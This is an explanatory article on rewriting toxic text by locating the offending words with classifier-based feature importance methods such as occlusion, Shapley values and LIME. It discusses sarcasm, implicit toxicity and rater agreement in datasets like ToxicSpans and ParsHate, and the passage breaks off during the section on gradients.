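# Using word-level explanations to locate and rewrite toxic text, including sarcasm and implicit toxicity

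## Toxic text, detoxification and word-level explanations

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of toxic (rude, insulting or hateful) text to remove the offence and keep the rest of the message. A website could suggest a milder wording to someone about to post an angry comment, and developers could use the same tools to clean the text on which they train language models. One method starts with a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Software then identifies the words that contributed most to the score, and a language model replaces them. This could plausibly work when the offence is in a swear word, but it is much less clear that it works when the offence comes from sarcasm or an allusion.

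### What counts as toxic

Most researchers take their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion. The service also gives narrower scores for insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit text and attacks on identity. It closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but its definition will remain in use because many datasets and rating instructions copy the wording.

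Perspective's definition of a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion is doubtful. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, cites an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. Toxic posts seem to keep some readers engaged. The raters who labelled Perspective's training data also followed a looser rule than the published one, since they could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone. Papers often conflate toxicity with hate speech, which targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. A comment can be toxic just for calling a stranger an idiot.

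Readers also disagree about what is toxic. Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, call toxicity an umbrella term for everything from condescension to racial abuse, and observe that annotators agree on the grave cases but diverge on the mild ones. In *Social Bias Frames*, by Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), three crowdworkers judged each of 44,671 social media posts, and pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. The Perspective API team found that raters' own identities affect how they label comments about identity. A classifier trained on such labels therefore learns the average reaction of a particular group of people, and that average is least informative for mild or indirect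 toxicity.

### What a toxicity classifier returns

A classifier of this kind takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9. Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub question, describes the number as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues explain that a toxicity score, such as 0.9, measures neither how severe a comment is nor what share of annotators would consider it toxic. Jigsaw scaled the score on a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. Researchers choose a threshold, such as 0.7, to get a yes-or-no verdict, but often don't report it. The classifier's only input is the text, so it can't take into account who is speaking or to whom. Banter between friends gets the same score as an attack by a stranger if the words are the same.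 The score also depends heavily on what the training data covered. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### What detoxification has to achieve

Lowering that score is easy if nothing else matters, since an empty text offends nobody. Dale and colleagues therefore define detoxification by three conditions that must hold together. Let $x$ be the toxic text and $y$ the rewrite. Let $\sigma$ be a function that labels a text toxic or neutral, $\delta$ a measure from 0 to 1 of how similar two texts are in meaning, and $\psi$ a measure from 0 to 1 of how fluent a text is. Then the rewrite must satisfy

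$$\sigma(y) = \text{neutral}, \qquad \delta(x,y) \ge t_\delta, \qquad \psi(y) \ge t_\psi$$

where $t_\delta$ and $t_\psi$ are thresholds that the user sets for the task. The threshold on meaning can't be 1. An insult is part of what its author meant, and removing it removes some meaning, so the aim is to keep the part that wasn't toxic. This is what researchers mean by content preservation, and nobody has a clean procedure for separating the two parts.

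A system can meet one condition at the expense of another, as Dale and colleagues showed by comparing systems on 10,000 toxic sentences. Machine translation from English into French and back kept the meaning very well, with a similarity of 0.91, but a classifier judged only 6% of the results non-toxic. A system that retrieved an existing polite sentence on a similar subject had 93% of its results judged non-toxic, but a similarity of only 0.33. A third system, which generated sentences with a model trained from scratch on little data, reached 80% non-toxic, but its output was close to gibberish, with a fluency score of 0.12.

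Detoxification methods fall into two families. In the first, a language model rewrites the whole text while a second model steers it away from toxic wording. Methods in the second family pick out the words to change and replace only those, an approach that Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) call target-then-replace in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*. They usually do this by masking and infilling, which means hiding the chosen words and having a language model fill the gaps.

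Dale and colleagues built one system of each kind and ran both on the complaint "no room for those stupid antics". Their whole-text system, ParaGeDi, returned "There's no space for all those adversities." Their target-then-replace system, CondBERT, returned "no room for those . . . those bizarre exploits". ParaGeDi's version reads better, but "adversities" are hardships, and the writer was complaining about someone's behaviour. CondBERT's version repeats "those" awkwardly but stays closer to the original meaning. Replacing single words tends to produce less fluent text, but it leaves most of the original unchanged, which preserves the meaning if the software picked the right words.

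### Asking a classifier which words mattered

The simplest way to pick out toxic words is with a list. CondBERT improves on this slightly by using a simple statistical model that learns one toxicity weight for each word in its vocabulary. A word has the same weight in every sentence, so this is in effect still a list, though no human had to write it.

Feature importance, also called attribution, gives each word in a single text a number for how much it contributed to the classification. Suppose a classifier gives "You forgot the attachment, you idiot" a toxicity score of 0.92 (the figures here are invented). Hiding "attachment" barely changes the score, but hiding "idiot" lowers it to 0.05, so "idiot" gets a high number and the other words get numbers near zero. Replacing "you idiot" with "Daniel" changes the classification to non-toxic and keeps the complaint about the attachment. A version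 of a text changed as little as possible to reverse its classification is called a counterfactual, and in cases like this one it is also a good detoxified version.

*XDetox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its system with the sentence "An ugly life for an ugly man." The system uses importance scores to find both instances of "ugly", masks them, and fills the gaps to produce "An amazing life for an ordinary man." It targets the right words but turns a bleak remark into a cheerful one, so finding the toxic words doesn't guarantee that the rest of the meaning survives.

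A second problem, which matters more for what follows, is that feature importance explains the classifier, and the classifier can be wrong about the text. In early tests of its own service, Jigsaw found that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just because they named an identity. An accurate explanation of that score would highlight "gay". It would have high faithfulness, meaning it reflects what the classifier relied on, but low plausibility, meaning hardly any human reader would mark the same word.

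### Toxicity without a toxic word

Explicit toxicity uses words that a reader can point to, such as insults ("idiot"), slurs and profanity. Implicit toxicity uses no such words, and the term covers several quite different things.

Sarcasm is the most familiar form of implicit toxicity. "Great job, it only took you four tries to spell your own name" contains no rude word, and its most prominent phrase is praise. Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers label about 44,000 comments, with separate labels for sarcastic, hostile, dismissive and condescending remarks.

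Stereotypes work by implication, as in Sap and colleagues' example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners will infer that women are less qualified, which the sentence never states. Deleting any single word either leaves the implication intact or makes the sentence incoherent.

Readers may need background knowledge to recognize that a cultural reference is toxic. *Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a set of offensive posts, a joke about nobody having time "to pick all that cotton". The joke is racist because it alludes to the enslaved Black people who were forced to pick cotton, but a reader who had never heard of American slavery would take it as a remark about farm work.

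Word lists also miss some synonyms for common insults. "The referee is a muppet" is a mild British way of calling someone a fool, and a list compiled from American comments would probably miss it. Strictly speaking, this is explicit toxicity, since anyone who knows the slang can point to the word. Word lists miss it, as they miss sarcasm, but only because they are too short. More data can fix that, though it may or may not help with sarcasm.

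### The claim

Bhan and colleagues argue that word-level explanations can capture complex forms of toxicity, such as those involving cultural references or sarcasm, whereas a list of toxic words captures toxicity only in part. They propose training a classifier on texts that people have labelled toxic or non-toxic, then computing feature importance for its predictions, so nobody has to draw up a toxic vocabulary. Recent language models such as BERT, which processes each word in the context of the words on both sides of it, encode higher-level features of language, so explanations of a classifier built on one should be able to reveal the complex forms too. They add that the classifier has to be accurate, or its explanations will be unreliable.

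The first half of the argument is sound, since the method needs no word list. It learns what counts as toxic from labels instead, and annotators disagree about those labels. The second half is weaker because a model may not use everything it can represent. BERT may well encode something about irony, but a classifier built on it may not rely on irony when it labels a text toxic, especially if swear words were enough to get most of its training examples right. Even if a classifier did recognise the sarcasm in "Great job", its verdict would be hard to explain with feature importance, which assigns a score to each word, because it is hard to say which word makes that sentence toxic.

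Bhan and colleagues don't test this part. They report results by dataset and by method of computing importance, along with a human ranking of rewrites of 20 texts from each dataset. They don't separate sarcasm or cultural references from plain insults in any of these results, and their example of the targeting step is a swear word.

Other work gives some reason for doubt. Sap and colleagues trained early GPT models to judge posts and to write out the stereotype that a post implied. The models did fairly well at the first task, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of about 79% for offensiveness, but poorly at the second. Those models are old now, but the gap between judging a post correctly and explaining it correctly matters here. Hallinan and colleagues took the opposite approach to Bhan's. Their system, MaRCo, finds suspect words by comparing the predictions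 of two language models, one trained on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. They argue that this catches much subtler toxicity than word lists or classifiers.

### The texts used for testing

Four test sets recur in this literature. The table's figures for the number of test texts and the average Perspective score before rewriting come from Lee and colleagues.

| Test set | What it contains | Texts | Average score |
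|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions (MAgr) | Offending remarks quoted by users of the blog Microaggressions.com | 298 | 0.258 |
| Social Bias Frames (SBF) | Posts from a Reddit forum on microaggressions that most annotators found offensive | 114 | 0.342 |
| DynaHate | Hateful texts that annotators wrote to slip past a hate speech classifier | 2,011 | 0.555 |
| Jigsaw | Sentences from online comments, chosen for their high toxicity scores | 10,000 | 0.738 |

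The SBF set is a small part of Sap and colleagues' corpus. DynaHate comes from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), for which trained annotators produced about 40,000 entries over four rounds, 54% of them hateful. The Jigsaw sentences are the 10,000 that Dale and colleagues' own classifier scored highest, so that set leans towards explicit toxicity.

The MAgr remarks score far below a threshold like 0.7 on average, even though people found them hurtful enough to post on a blog about such remarks. If the classifier doesn't label a text toxic, there is no toxic label for a word-level explanation to explain.

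Hallinan and colleagues introduced the first three sets to detoxification because they wanted subtler texts than the Jigsaw comments. None of the three is purely implicit, though, and one of their examples from DynaHate contains a slur. A good average on DynaHate could therefore come entirely from the easy cases. Bhan and colleagues use the same three names for different selections, of 425, 557 and 662 texts. Their SBF set must differ from Hallinan's, which has only 206 texts even with the validation portion included. Bhan and colleagues also ran their method only on texts already classified as toxic, so the test excluded any sarcastic remark that the classifier had labelled non-toxic.

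## Deciding whether a text has a toxic part that can be marked

Target-then-replace relies on a toxic text having a part that can be targeted. To find out how often this is the case, researchers have asked people to highlight the toxic span in toxic posts, which is the stretch of characters responsible for the toxicity. In ToxicSpans, a widely used English collection, nearly half of the posts ended up with nothing highlighted.

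### How raters marked the ToxicSpans posts

For *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) used Civil Comments, a public archive of 1.2 million reader comments. For about 30,000 of these, at least half of the original raters had judged the comment toxic. The team drew 11,035 of the toxic comments at random and paid three crowdworkers per post to highlight the toxic word sequences. Raters were supposed to highlight nothing if they ticked either of two boxes, one for posts that weren't toxic after all and one for posts they would have had to highlight in full.

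The team then merged the three versions character by character, keeping a character only if more than half of the raters (at least two of the three) had highlighted it. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same data, reports two to seven raters per post but the same majority rule.

In the vast majority of posts, the spans that a majority of raters highlighted covered less than a fifth of the text. "Stupid" and "idiot" were among the most common. About 5,000 posts had no such span, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues give two reasons. Raters often didn't highlight the same characters, so none reached a majority. Some posts are also toxic as a whole, such as a sarcastic one hinting that people of some origin are inferior, which makes it hard to attribute the toxicity to any particular part.

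### How well the raters agreed

To measure agreement, the team had five people mark each of 87 randomly chosen posts and computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of characters on which two raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how much each of them highlights. Suppose one rater highlights "stupid" (6 characters) in a 200-character post and another highlights "stupid ideas" (12). They agree on 194 characters, so $P_o = 0.97$. Most of these are characters that neither would ever have marked, and $P_e = 0.03 \times 0.06 + 0.97 \times 0.94 \approx 0.914$. Kappa is therefore 0.65. If the second rater had highlighted nothing, kappa would have been 0.

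The average was 0.48 over all 87 posts, 0.55 over the 51 that a majority of the five found toxic, and 0.65 over the 31 that all five found toxic. So people who agree that a post is toxic also agree reasonably well on where the toxicity is, about as well as the two raters in the invented example.

At least half of the original raters had called each of these 87 posts toxic, but for 36 of them (41%) most of the new raters did not. When most raters highlight nothing in a post, no character in it can be highlighted by a majority. If the sample is typical, disagreement over whether a post is toxic would by itself leave around 4,500 of the 11,035 posts without a span, which is most of the 5,000 that have none. With only 87 posts in the sample, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Still, the result suggests that posts that are toxic only as a whole are a minority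 of those without a span.

Data on hate speech give a similar result. In HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 English social media posts, annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares the highlights on posts at the border between hateful and offensive. For each pair of annotators, it divides the number of words both marked by the number at least one marked. This overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference well within chance. Annotators who disagreed about the label therefore agreed on the words about as much as those who chose the same label. The comparison doesn't cover the harder disagreement over whether a post is offensive at all.

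Agreeing on which words to highlight is generally not much harder than agreeing on a text's label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words across the whole of HateXplain. For a Brazilian collection annotated by two experts, it reports 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlighted words.

### Marking implicit hate in Persian tweets

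Most toxic spans in ToxicSpans are insults, so its agreement figures are weak evidence of how well annotators agree on implicit toxicity. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) measured implicit toxicity separately. Three native speakers read 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 and labelled 31% of them hateful, counting hostility to political groups as hate. For each hateful tweet, they recorded whether the hate was explicit or implicit and highlighted the shortest segment that justified the label.

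For explicit hate, the annotators usually marked a hateful word. For implicit hate, they marked the metaphor, sarcastic phrase or allusion that carried the hostility. If no such device stood apart from the rest, they marked the smallest hostile clause. The instructions therefore always gave them something to mark, and they had no option to label a tweet as hateful as a whole. As in ToxicSpans, a character stayed in the final span only if a majority had marked it, but the annotators also discussed the cases that voting didn't settle.

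| | Explicit hate | Implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the span (kappa) | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Share of the tweet's characters in the span | 17% | 31% |
| Spans containing a named entity | 13% | 43% |
| Tweets that needed discussion after the vote | 6% | 16% |

The spans for implicit hate are nearly twice as long, and 57% of them are whole clauses. This makes them harder to handle by replacing words, because replacing an insult keeps the author's claim, but replacing a whole clause often changes the claim itself. Many of the implicit spans also mention a politician or a historical figure, and replacing the name would change who the tweet is about.

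Agreement also varied with the strategy. It was lowest, at 0.43, for cultural and historical references, which account for 48% of the implicit tweets. Sarcasm and figurative language (36%) reached 0.55, and other indirect means (16%) reached 0.58. Bokaei and colleagues found that annotators disagreed over references mainly because some recognised an allusion that others missed. With sarcasm, they disagreed over whether a figurative remark was hateful or merely critical. More background knowledge could therefore settle only the disputes over references.

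These figures come from few tweets. Only 7% of the hateful tweets, roughly 220, are implicit, and fewer than 80 of those use sarcasm or figurative language. Agreement on sarcasm can also be much lower. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), people annotated Reddit comments in six languages with the preceding conversation in view. Kappa averaged 0.19 on whether a comment's toxic implication was sarcastic.

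### Three places where toxicity can sit

Lists of implicit toxicity usually sort it by rhetorical strategy. One of the longer lists, with 15 categories, is in *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang et al., 2025), which describes a dataset of 53,622 French forum comments. GPT-4o-mini was given these categories and used them to explain each comment. For detoxification, it is more useful to sort the strategies by where in the text a reader could mark the toxicity.

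| Where the toxicity sits | Strategies from the ToxiFrench list |
|---|---|
| In a word or symbol | Visual toxicity (degrading emojis or images) |
| In a clause or the whole text | Deceptive benevolence (a hateful proposal in polite form); microaggression (a neutral-sounding remark that stigmatises); pseudo-rational manipulation (a show of logic or science); normalization (presenting a violent or stigmatising idea as natural); quoting with endorsement |
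| In the relation between the text and outside knowledge | Dog-whistle (code that insiders understand); toxic inversion (swapping oppressor and oppressed); toxic misrepresentation (caricaturing an opponent's position); passive mockery (mocking repetition) |

Edgy humour, also on the list, could go in any row. The other four categories cover people who criticise toxic speech or quote it without approval, and messages whose stance or target is unclear. These aren't ways of being toxic. The first row is nearly empty because the list is about implicit toxicity.

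A ToxicSpans post shows the easy case: "What if his opinion is that most other commenters are idiots?" The raters marked "idiots", six of about 65 characters. Replacing that word with "wrong" removes the insult and keeps the hypothetical question.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues illustrate toxicity in a whole text with the post "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture", whose writer then asks when it will stop. "Portlanders" is an ordinary word for people from Portland. "Ruining" is the harshest word in the post, but people also use it in harmless complaints. Without "and ruining the culture", the writer would still be tired of a group of people for moving and would still want it to stop. The hostility comes from blaming a whole group and wishing it away, which is spread across both sentences. The final annotation is empty. Under the ParsHate rule, an annotator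 would have had to choose the smallest hostile clause, probably "ruining the culture", and the same post would have counted as having a toxic part only because the rule was different.

Sometimes only a few words make a clause toxic. The scale Delaval and colleagues use to rate toxicity includes the remark "You speak well for an Arab guy". "You speak well" is a compliment, and adding "for an Arab guy" makes it an insult. A reader can mark those four words, and deleting them leaves something harmless. Schouten and colleagues distinguish two degrees of implicit toxicity: plainly asserting something offensive without toxic words, and stating one thing while implying another. The complaint about Portlanders is closer to the first and the compliment to the second. The compliment is still easier to repair, so how indirect a remark is doesn't determine whether someone can mark its toxic part.

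The hardest ParsHate examples depend on knowledge of events. One tweet tells some people to stop talking about religion and adds, "when they hug Chávez's mother, this whole crowd is all the same". Bokaei and colleagues explain that Mahmoud Ahmadinejad embraced Hugo Chávez's mother at Chávez's funeral, which became a religious controversy in Iran. A reader who doesn't know this sees only a vague generalisation. An annotator can highlight the words about the hug, but none of them is offensive in itself. Bokaei and colleagues conclude that implicit hate lies "in the relationship between the text and an external referent" and not in any word that one could locate, although their dataset's annotators had marked spans in such tweets. These marks are useful for finding the allusion, but removing it is a different task from removing an insult.

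A dog-whistle falls between a toxic word and a toxic allusion. On some French forums, "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. One comment in ToxiFrench says that something is no more expensive than teachers and Swedes, and GPT-4o-mini interpreted it as a remark about prices. The toxic part is a single word, as with "idiots", but only a reader who knows the code would mark it, because "Suédois" simply means Swedes in most French sentences.

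### What an empty annotation means

An empty annotation in ToxicSpans could mean that no part of the post is toxic on its own, or only that the raters didn't agree on a part. The majority rule gives the same empty result if two of three raters tick "not toxic", if two tick the box for the whole post, or if each highlights a different word. Pavlopoulos and colleagues released every rater's highlights and ticks, so anyone can separate these cases, but they don't report how many posts fall into each.

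Some of the empty posts clearly have a part that could be marked. "Or maybe we should place a tax on stupid ideas like yours" has no toxic span in the final data, although "stupid" is among the most common spans elsewhere in it. This is one of four posts printed in the paper that annotators left empty but in which a span detector marked something. The others complain about "this crap" in a news outlet, a man's "stupid cap" and an argument that the commenter calls bullshit. All four insult a thing rather than a person. This fits the finding in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (Pachinger et al., 2025) that annotators disagree especially often about toxic statements with non-human targets. The raters probably saw the word "stupid" but disagreed about whether calling an idea stupid is toxic.

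That explanation doesn't cover every case. Pavlopoulos and colleagues list another post with an empty annotation, although it personally insults someone as a "despicable piece of trash". Teams that worked with the data also reported plain mistakes, such as toxic words that the raters missed and repeated insults that they marked only once.

Lack of background knowledge probably also leads raters to leave some annotations empty. The post about Portlanders may be a joke. Oregonians often complain about Californians moving north, and its author may be reversing that complaint to mock the people who make it. The ToxicSpans raters most often came from Venezuela and the United States, and a rater in Venezuela would have little reason to know about the complaint.

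Different marks can also be compatible. Schouten and colleagues reviewed 47 English comments and classified the annotators' disagreements about what each comment implied. Depending on the question, the annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected errors and counted answers they accepted as equally right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. One comment discussed President Erdoğan, religion and the earthquakes in Turkey. One annotator thought its main point was that Turkish Muslims had been harmed, while the others thought it was that Erdoğan or the government had behaved badly, and they accepted each other's readings. If three raters highlight three different phrases because of differences like these, a majority rule discards all three, though each may have found a toxic part.

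Even so, some texts are toxic only as a whole. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) re-annotated posts from ToxicSpans, HateXplain and other collections, and their annotators could mark either individual words or the entire sentence. They marked the entire sentence in 33% of the toxic examples. In ToxicSpans, the final span covers the whole post in only 34 cases, most of them just a few words long, because raters were told to tick a box instead of marking the whole post. The 33% is probably too high for ordinary comments, because some of the TRuST texts come from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written texts built to contain implicit hate, and because annotators who wanted to mark just a clause may have marked the whole sentence instead.

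An empty annotation is therefore good evidence that raters did not agree on a toxic part, but only weak evidence that the post has none. For studying sarcasm or insinuation with ToxicSpans, it is better to check the individual raters' annotations and select the posts for which most of them ticked the whole-post box. Treating all 5,000 empty posts as implicit toxicity would include thousands that most raters may not have found toxic.

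Detoxification software has to make the same decision without raters, and the toxicity score isn't enough to make it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier on 2,778 toxic comments from another collection. The average score was 0.94 for comments in which their span detector found a toxic span and 0.80 for the rest. Both averages are above a threshold such as 0.7, so software that used only the score would look for toxic words in both groups. Feature importance doesn't solve this problem, because some word always gets the highest value. A span detector trained on ToxicSpans can return an empty answer, but it learned when to do so from posts that were left unmarked for all of these different reasons.

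## Scoring how much each word contributes to a toxic verdict

Some methods of computing feature importance change the text and run the classifier again, while others use the classifier's internal calculations. Nearly all of them rely on an assumption about what the text would be like without a given word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of the disagreements between methods to differences in these assumptions.

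In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the toxicity score of a text $x$ with $n$ words, and $\phi_i$ is the importance of word $i$. This importance is positive if the word raised the score and negative if the word lowered it.

### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method. The software removes one word, or puts something neutral in its place, and measures how far the score falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

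Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$.

Take the sentence "Wrong again, idiot", which contains a single insult. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence and all its shorter versions these scores (the figures are invented):

| Words kept | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| wrong | 0.14 |
| again | 0.02 |
| idiot | 0.92 |
| wrong, again | 0.20 |
| wrong, idiot | 0.96 |
| again, idiot | 0.92 |
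| wrong, again, idiot | 0.96 |

Removing "idiot" lowers the toxicity score from 0.96 to 0.20, so the word's contribution is 0.76. Removing only "wrong" lowers the score to 0.92, so its contribution is 0.04. Removing only "again" doesn't change the score, so its contribution is 0.

Occlusion ranks the three words sensibly but underrates "wrong". The word raises the score from 0.02 to 0.14 on its own, but adds only 0.04 next to an insult because the score is already close to its maximum.

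Occlusion measures a word's importance by how much the toxicity score drops when the word is removed. This can hide insults when a comment contains two. Suppose "You clown, you idiot" scores 0.97, and still scores 0.95 after either insult is removed. Occlusion then gives each insult an importance of only 0.02, so software that changes only words with high importance would leave both in place.

### Shapley values

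Shapley values avoid this problem by testing each word in every possible combination with the others. The idea comes from a 1953 paper in game theory by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the toxicity score. Imagine adding the words to an empty text in random order and noting how much the score changes when word $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

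$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all words, $S$ is a set of words that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the text keeps only the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

Three words have six possible orders. "Wrong" comes first in two of them, raising the score by 0.12 each time. In one order it follows only "again" and adds 0.18, and in another it follows only "idiot" and adds 0.04. It comes last in the remaining two and adds 0.04 each time. The average is

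$$\phi_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2(0.12) + 0.18 + 0.04 + 2(0.04)}{6} = 0.09$$

The same calculation for "idiot" gives $(2 \times 0.90 + 0.82 + 0.90 + 2 \times 0.76)/6 = 0.84$, and for "again" it gives $0.06/6 = 0.01$.

| | wrong | again | idiot | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The Shapley values, unlike the occlusion values, add up to 0.94, the difference between the scores of the full sentence (0.96) and the empty one (0.02). In the comment with two insults, each insult would get a Shapley value of 0.475 instead of an occlusion value of 0.02, if the empty text again scores 0.02.

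In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) want an importance score to have three properties. The first is this exact sum, which they call local accuracy. The second is that a feature missing from the input gets zero. The third, consistency, is that if a classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are present, the word's importance must not fall. They proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

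Calculating Shapley values exactly means scoring every combination of words in a comment. A 20-word comment has 1,048,576 combinations, and each further word doubles the number, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of them.

### Fitting a simple formula to altered copies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also tests many combinations, but it fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

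1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original text and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies that keep most of the words count for more.
4. Choose the few words that best predict the scores, and fit a linear formula to them.

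The formula is $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if the copy contains word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting step picks the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error,

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

and these coefficients are the importance scores.

When all eight versions of "Wrong again, idiot" are weighted equally, the best formula has coefficients of 0.095, 0.015 and 0.845 and a constant of 0.04. These coefficients are close to the Shapley values, but the formula predicts a score of 0.995 for the full sentence, while the classifier gave it 0.96. No set of three coefficients could match all eight scores, because "wrong" adds a different amount depending on which other words are present. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the original text, there may be no faithful linear explanation.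 This is a serious limitation for toxicity that comes only from several words together.

Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of fit gives exact Shapley values under certain conditions. The formula has to match the classifier exactly on the full text and on the empty one, there must be no penalty for using many words, and every other copy has to get the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

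where $|z|$ is the number of words kept. This method is KernelSHAP. For three words, all six partial versions get the same weight of 1/3, so the only change from the equal-weight fit is the exact match at both ends. This lowers each coefficient by 0.005, to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.84, which are the Shapley values from before. With longer texts, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the copies, so its results are estimates.

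LIME gives most weight to copies that resemble the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives most weight to copies that keep nearly all or very few of the words. For a 20-word comment, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.05 to a copy with one word missing or only one word left, but about 0.000001 to a copy with half the words. Its results therefore depend heavily on how the classifier treats isolated words.

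For text, LIME records only whether a word is present, so repeated words share one score. In "An ugly life for an ugly man", both instances of "ugly" would get the same score, and detoxification software couldn't identify which one mattered more. LIME also creates its altered copies of the text at random, so a second run can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues consider their method fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds sources of uncertainty in LIME that users shouldn't overlook.

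Another choice is whether to explain the probability $p$ or its logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the unbounded number that a classifier typically converts into a probability at the last step. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that logits suit a linear formula better but are less directly connected to the final decision. The choice can considerably change the relative importance of words. In the example above, occlusion makes "idiot" 19 times as important as "wrong" on probabilities, but only about 6 times as important on logits.

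### What takes the place of a missing word

All of these methods run the classifier on texts that nobody wrote, and a word's importance depends on how those texts are made. Software can delete the word, replace it with the mask symbol that models such as BERT use for a hidden word, or substitute a neutral word. Suppose, again with invented scores, that "Wrong again" scores 0.20, the version with a mask symbol 0.35, and "Wrong again, friend" 0.12. Subtracting each from the original sentence's 0.96 gives "idiot" an importance of 0.76, 0.61 or 0.84.

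Each replacement has its own problem. Deleting a word can break the grammar or change the meaning. Removing "not" from "You are not an idiot" produces an insult, so "not" gets a negative score, which is reasonable in this case. BERT learned language partly by guessing masked words, but developers usually train the toxicity classifier built on it with complete comments, so this training does little to determine how the classifier reacts to a mask symbol. A neutral word keeps the grammar, but someone has to decide what is neutral, and "friend" after "Wrong again" could seem friendly or sarcastic.

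Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise this problem for images in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A score may fall after someone alters the input simply because the network was not trained on anything like the altered version. They suspect that Shapley values have the same problem, since the calculation includes mixtures unlike any real input. Removing 15 words from a 20-word comment leaves only fragments, and a classifier trained on comments could give them almost any score.

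One solution is to fill the gap with words that would plausibly appear there and average the scores. In Shapley terms, this replaces $v(S)$ with the expected score given the words in $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee define their values this way, but simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, an assumption that doesn't hold for words in a sentence.

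Sarpong and Commey describe a disagreement about whether replacements should be plausible. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that plausible replacements confuse association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the alternative tests a model on inputs that never occur. Toxic text gives a good reason to be cautious about plausible replacements. In "You absolute idiot", a language model filling the last position would often choose another insult. The score would then barely fall, so "idiot" would get little credit, and "absolute" would get some because it makes an insult likely. Detoxification requires knowing how the score changes when the insult is gone, so a harmless replacement is probably better, even if it is less natural.

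### Gradients and integrated gradients

A classifier turns each word into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, before it does anything else. The gradient shows how fast the toxicity score changes when these numbers change slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding itself gives a quick importance score, known as gradient times input:

$$\phi_i = \sum_d e_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,d}}$$

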